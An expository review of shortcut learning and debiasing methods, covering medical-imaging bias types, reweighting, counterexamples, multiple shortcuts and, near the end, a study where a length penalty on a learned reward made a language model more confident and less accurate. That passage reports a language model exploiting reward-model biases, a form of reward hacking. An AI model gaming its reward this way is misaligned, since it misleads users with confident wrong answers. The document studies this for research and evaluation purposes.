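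Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested causal types more directly in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) by creating each type in the same medical images. They reused the eleven combinations of medical dataset and patient attribute from the 2023 study of subgroup separability, and altered the data for half of the diseased patients in one group.

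| Type of disparity | What the researchers did to these patients |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | Removed them from the dataset |
| Presentation | Made their images less sharp |
| Annotation | Labelled them healthy |

They compared ordinary training with adversarial training that removes group information, and tested both on data without the added bias. As Jones and Glocker also report, removing this information helped the disadvantaged group only when the group was easy to identify from the image. Even then, it helped under the presentation disparity but brought little benefit under the other two.

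The presentation result probably applies less widely than its name suggests. The researchers blurred only images of diseased patients in one group, so the added blur was a sign of both the disease and the group in training, and it was absent from the test images. The blur is more like the ruler beside a suspicious lesion than a disease that looks different in men and women. Stripping can remove such a trace, but it can't help a model learn what a disease looks like in patients whose typical images were missing from the training data.

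The researchers repeated the experiment with a method that removes group information separately for each diagnosis, the conditional constraint that Veitch and colleagues recommend when the disease causes the signs in the image. The results followed the same trends. In this study, the kind of bias and how easily the group could be identified from the image mattered more than whether the constraint was conditional.

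### Choosing which groups to balance

Alloula and colleagues kept the type of bias fixed and varied the groups that the remedies used. Besides the X-rays with pacemakers, they used handwritten digits, celebrity faces and online comments. In each dataset, the cue matched the label more often in one of two groups than in the other, in the same proportions as for the two sexes in the X-rays. The table shows the accuracy for whichever of these two groups did worse, averaged over the four datasets and two methods of reweighting.

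| What the researchers balanced | Accuracy, worse-off group | Gap between groups, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| The two groups | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Group and label | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Cue and label | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Cue and label, with half the annotations wrong | 74.1% | 5.6 |
| Cue, label and group | 79.2% | 2.0 |

In these experiments, balancing the data by sex was no better than balancing random groups, though a developer might well try it after noticing that a model was worse for one sex. Balancing by cue and label halved the gap between the groups without using group membership. Across all four remedies, using the two groups lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

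Alloula and colleagues explain this by how close each choice of groups can bring the training data to the unbiased test data. There are eight combinations of cue, label and group, each making up an eighth of the test data. If $p_g$ is the share of combination $g$ after reweighting, their published distances equal

$$\sum_{g=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8} \ln \frac{1/8}{p_g}.$$

The distance is 0.527 before reweighting, and balancing by group, or by group and label, doesn't change it. Balancing by cue and label reduces it to 0.113, and balancing by all three reduces it to zero. The distance correlated strongly with performance on the test data, with absolute correlations of 0.73 to 0.97. However, nearly all the distances are either 0.527 or below 0.2, so the correlations mostly reflect whether the balancing included both cue and label.

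Selection created the association in every dataset, so these results can't show whether the causal type matters. They do show that a remedy can fail because it uses the wrong variable, even when the method suits the type of bias.

### Whether the data contain counterexamples

Most schemes leave out a simple question: does the dataset contain any examples in which the cue and label don't match? Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, state the condition formally. If $B$ is the unwanted cue and $Y$ the label, then for every label $y$ and every cue value $b$,

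$$P(B = b \mid Y = y) > 0.$$

A count of two invented datasets shows why this matters.

| Dataset | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few counterexamples | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| No counterexamples | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

In the first dataset, giving each counterexample a weight of 19 makes the total weights of the four groups equal. The second has no counterexamples to weight, as when each hospital supplies only one diagnosis. Training on the worst group doesn't help either, because the groups where the shortcut fails are empty. Nor does a conditional penalty, because there are no waterbirds on land to compare with those on water. Kavak and colleagues conclude that removing the bias is generally impossible without further guidance.

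The *OoD-Bench* measure barely reflects this difference. With a balanced test set, $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.45 for the first dataset and 0.50 for the second. Yang and colleagues come closer to capturing it, because they check whether the test data contain any combination of attribute and label that is absent from training. Neither form of balancing helped with the type that has such unseen combinations.

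Kavak and colleagues also argue that the causal type is largely irrelevant when the label causes the input, as a disease causes the signs on a scan. They apply the conditional constraint whether the association comes from a common cause, selection or an effect of the label. This is close to earlier work, because that constraint already suits all four of Kaur's types of cue when the label causes the input. On six datasets, their method did as well as or better than existing ones.

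For many medical images, then, developers still need to know whether counterexamples exist and whether a cue's association with the label should persist, but they may not need to know whether that association comes from confounding or selection. Kavak and colleagues make an exception for effects of the label that carry useful, stable information, which a model should be free to use.

If a dataset has no counterexamples, developers have to collect or create some. If it has enough, they can also reweight the data.

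### When counterexamples are scarce

A dataset can meet the formal condition and still be hard to use. If only one of 1,000 waterbird pictures shows the bird on land, that picture needs a weight of 999 to balance the others, and a network could simply memorise it.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five remedies on small artificial and real image datasets with an extremely strong association between cue and label. The validation data used to tune each method had the same association. Earlier evaluations often had plenty of counterexamples for tuning, which made the methods look more practical than they were.

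Two of the remedies were group DRO, which trains on the worst group, and DFR, which retrains the last layer on a small balanced set. The other three used explanations of the model's decisions. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both find the direction in the network's features that represents the cue. P-ClArC then suppresses that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the model for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes images just enough to alter the model's decision and adds the results to the training data.

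The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. This fits the counterexample condition, since CFKD adds new examples while DFR depends on the few that exist. But Bender also helped develop CFKD. The comparison may also understate what group DRO can do, because the researchers applied it to an already biased model, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

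Every method except CFKD required labels showing which examples had the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore ran these methods once with the true groups and once with groups inferred by SpRAy, a tool that clusters maps of the image regions a model relies on. SpRAy worked poorly on complex features and very small groups, so having few counterexamples made it harder both to find the groups and to correct the model.

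Tuning was unreliable too. If a validation set has five counterexamples, getting one more of them right raises accuracy on that group by 20 percentage points, so the setting that scores best may do so by chance.

Yang and colleagues suggest tuning without group labels by choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Across six datasets, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points below the best possible choice with this method, and 15.0 points below it when models were chosen by overall accuracy. However, four of the six datasets have class imbalance, which worst-class accuracy can detect directly. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the images in each class, a model that uses only the background scores 95% on its worst class, so this criterion would favour the shortcut.

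### Several cues at once

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real images often have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background matches the car's type 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Neither cue matches the type in only 0.25% of the pictures. In the paper's experiments, many remedies reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on the other.

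They measured reliance on the object by how much accuracy falls when only the object is unusual. This measure can rise even if the model gives the object no extra weight. Suppose the car's shape makes the correct type nine times as likely as the wrong one. A model that combines the clues ideally multiplies these odds by 19 for each cue that points to the correct type, and divides them by 19 for each that points to the wrong one. With the usual background and an unusual object, the odds are

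$$9 \times 19 \times \tfrac{1}{19} = 9,$$

so the model is right. If a remedy removes only the background's influence, the odds become $9/19$, or about 0.47, and the model is wrong. The background had been cancelling out the object's effect. Some of what looks like a strengthened shortcut may therefore be one that was already there.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, apparently because carton factories put their names on them. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the test pictures, ResNet-50, a standard network, labelled many other objects as cartons, and its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

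Training on pictures with altered textures, which is meant to reduce reliance on texture, weakened the watermark shortcut by one measure and strengthened it by another. The watermark lowered overall accuracy by 17.3 points instead of 26.7, but raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points instead of 40. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the 12-point increase amounts to six pictures.

To avoid the problem, Li and colleagues propose using a separate kind of augmentation for each known shortcut. Their method doesn't require labels showing which pictures contain which cue, but someone has to know what the shortcuts are. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real data contain several shortcuts and that any set of edits covers only some of them.

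### Models trained on learned rewards

The same pattern can appear when developers train a language model on a learned reward. A reward model trained on people's preferences scores each answer, and the language model learns to produce answers with higher scores. Reward models often favour long answers, so developers may subtract a penalty for length from the score.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this with a small Llama model. They replaced the reward $R$ with

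$$R' = R - \lambda \frac{n}{100},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer. They trained four models for each of three values of $\lambda$.

| Measure | No penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | Strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |
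| AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones by confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate, though its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway.

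The rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, and some of that loss may come from brevity. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish substitution, in which the model relies more on another unwanted feature, from overcorrection, in which quality falls without that added reliance. Both could have happened here.

Developers usually check such a remedy on a fixed collection of answers, which can miss the problem because training changes the answers a model gives. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from a fixed collection can always distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer in it is known. They propose examining answers from the retrained model and measuring several unwanted features, such as length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a bias was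 gone rather than replaced.

They also tested an existing length correction on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers on one benchmark after the correction. On a mathematics benchmark, the correction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points in one case.

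### Why one remedy can reduce several shortcuts

Stojnić and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 2026, when a layer trained only against compression traces also made networks less sensitive to resizing and camera type. How the cues relate to one another could explain the difference. The compression, resizing and camera traces may overlap in the fine detail of the pixels, whereas a car's background and the object beside it occupy different parts of the picture, so hiding one leaves the other intact. With length and confidence, reducing one can even increase the other, because cutting a hedge such as "I'm not certain, but" makes an answer shorter and more confident.

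The strength of the remaining cues probably matters as well. In UrbanCars, a model that can't use the background still has an object that indicates the correct class 95% of the time. In ordinary ImageNet, compression is only weakly associated with the class, so a network relied on it little and had little need to replace it. A direct test would tie two cues to the class with equal strength, using compression and resizing in one version and compression and a watermark in another. If shared patterns are the explanation, removing the compression trace should weaken the resizing shortcut but not the watermark shortcut.

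Until someone runs such a test, developers can't assume that a remedy will increase or decrease a model's reliance on other cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that evaluations usually confirm only that a model avoids the known shortcut, so they can miss a switch to an unknown one.
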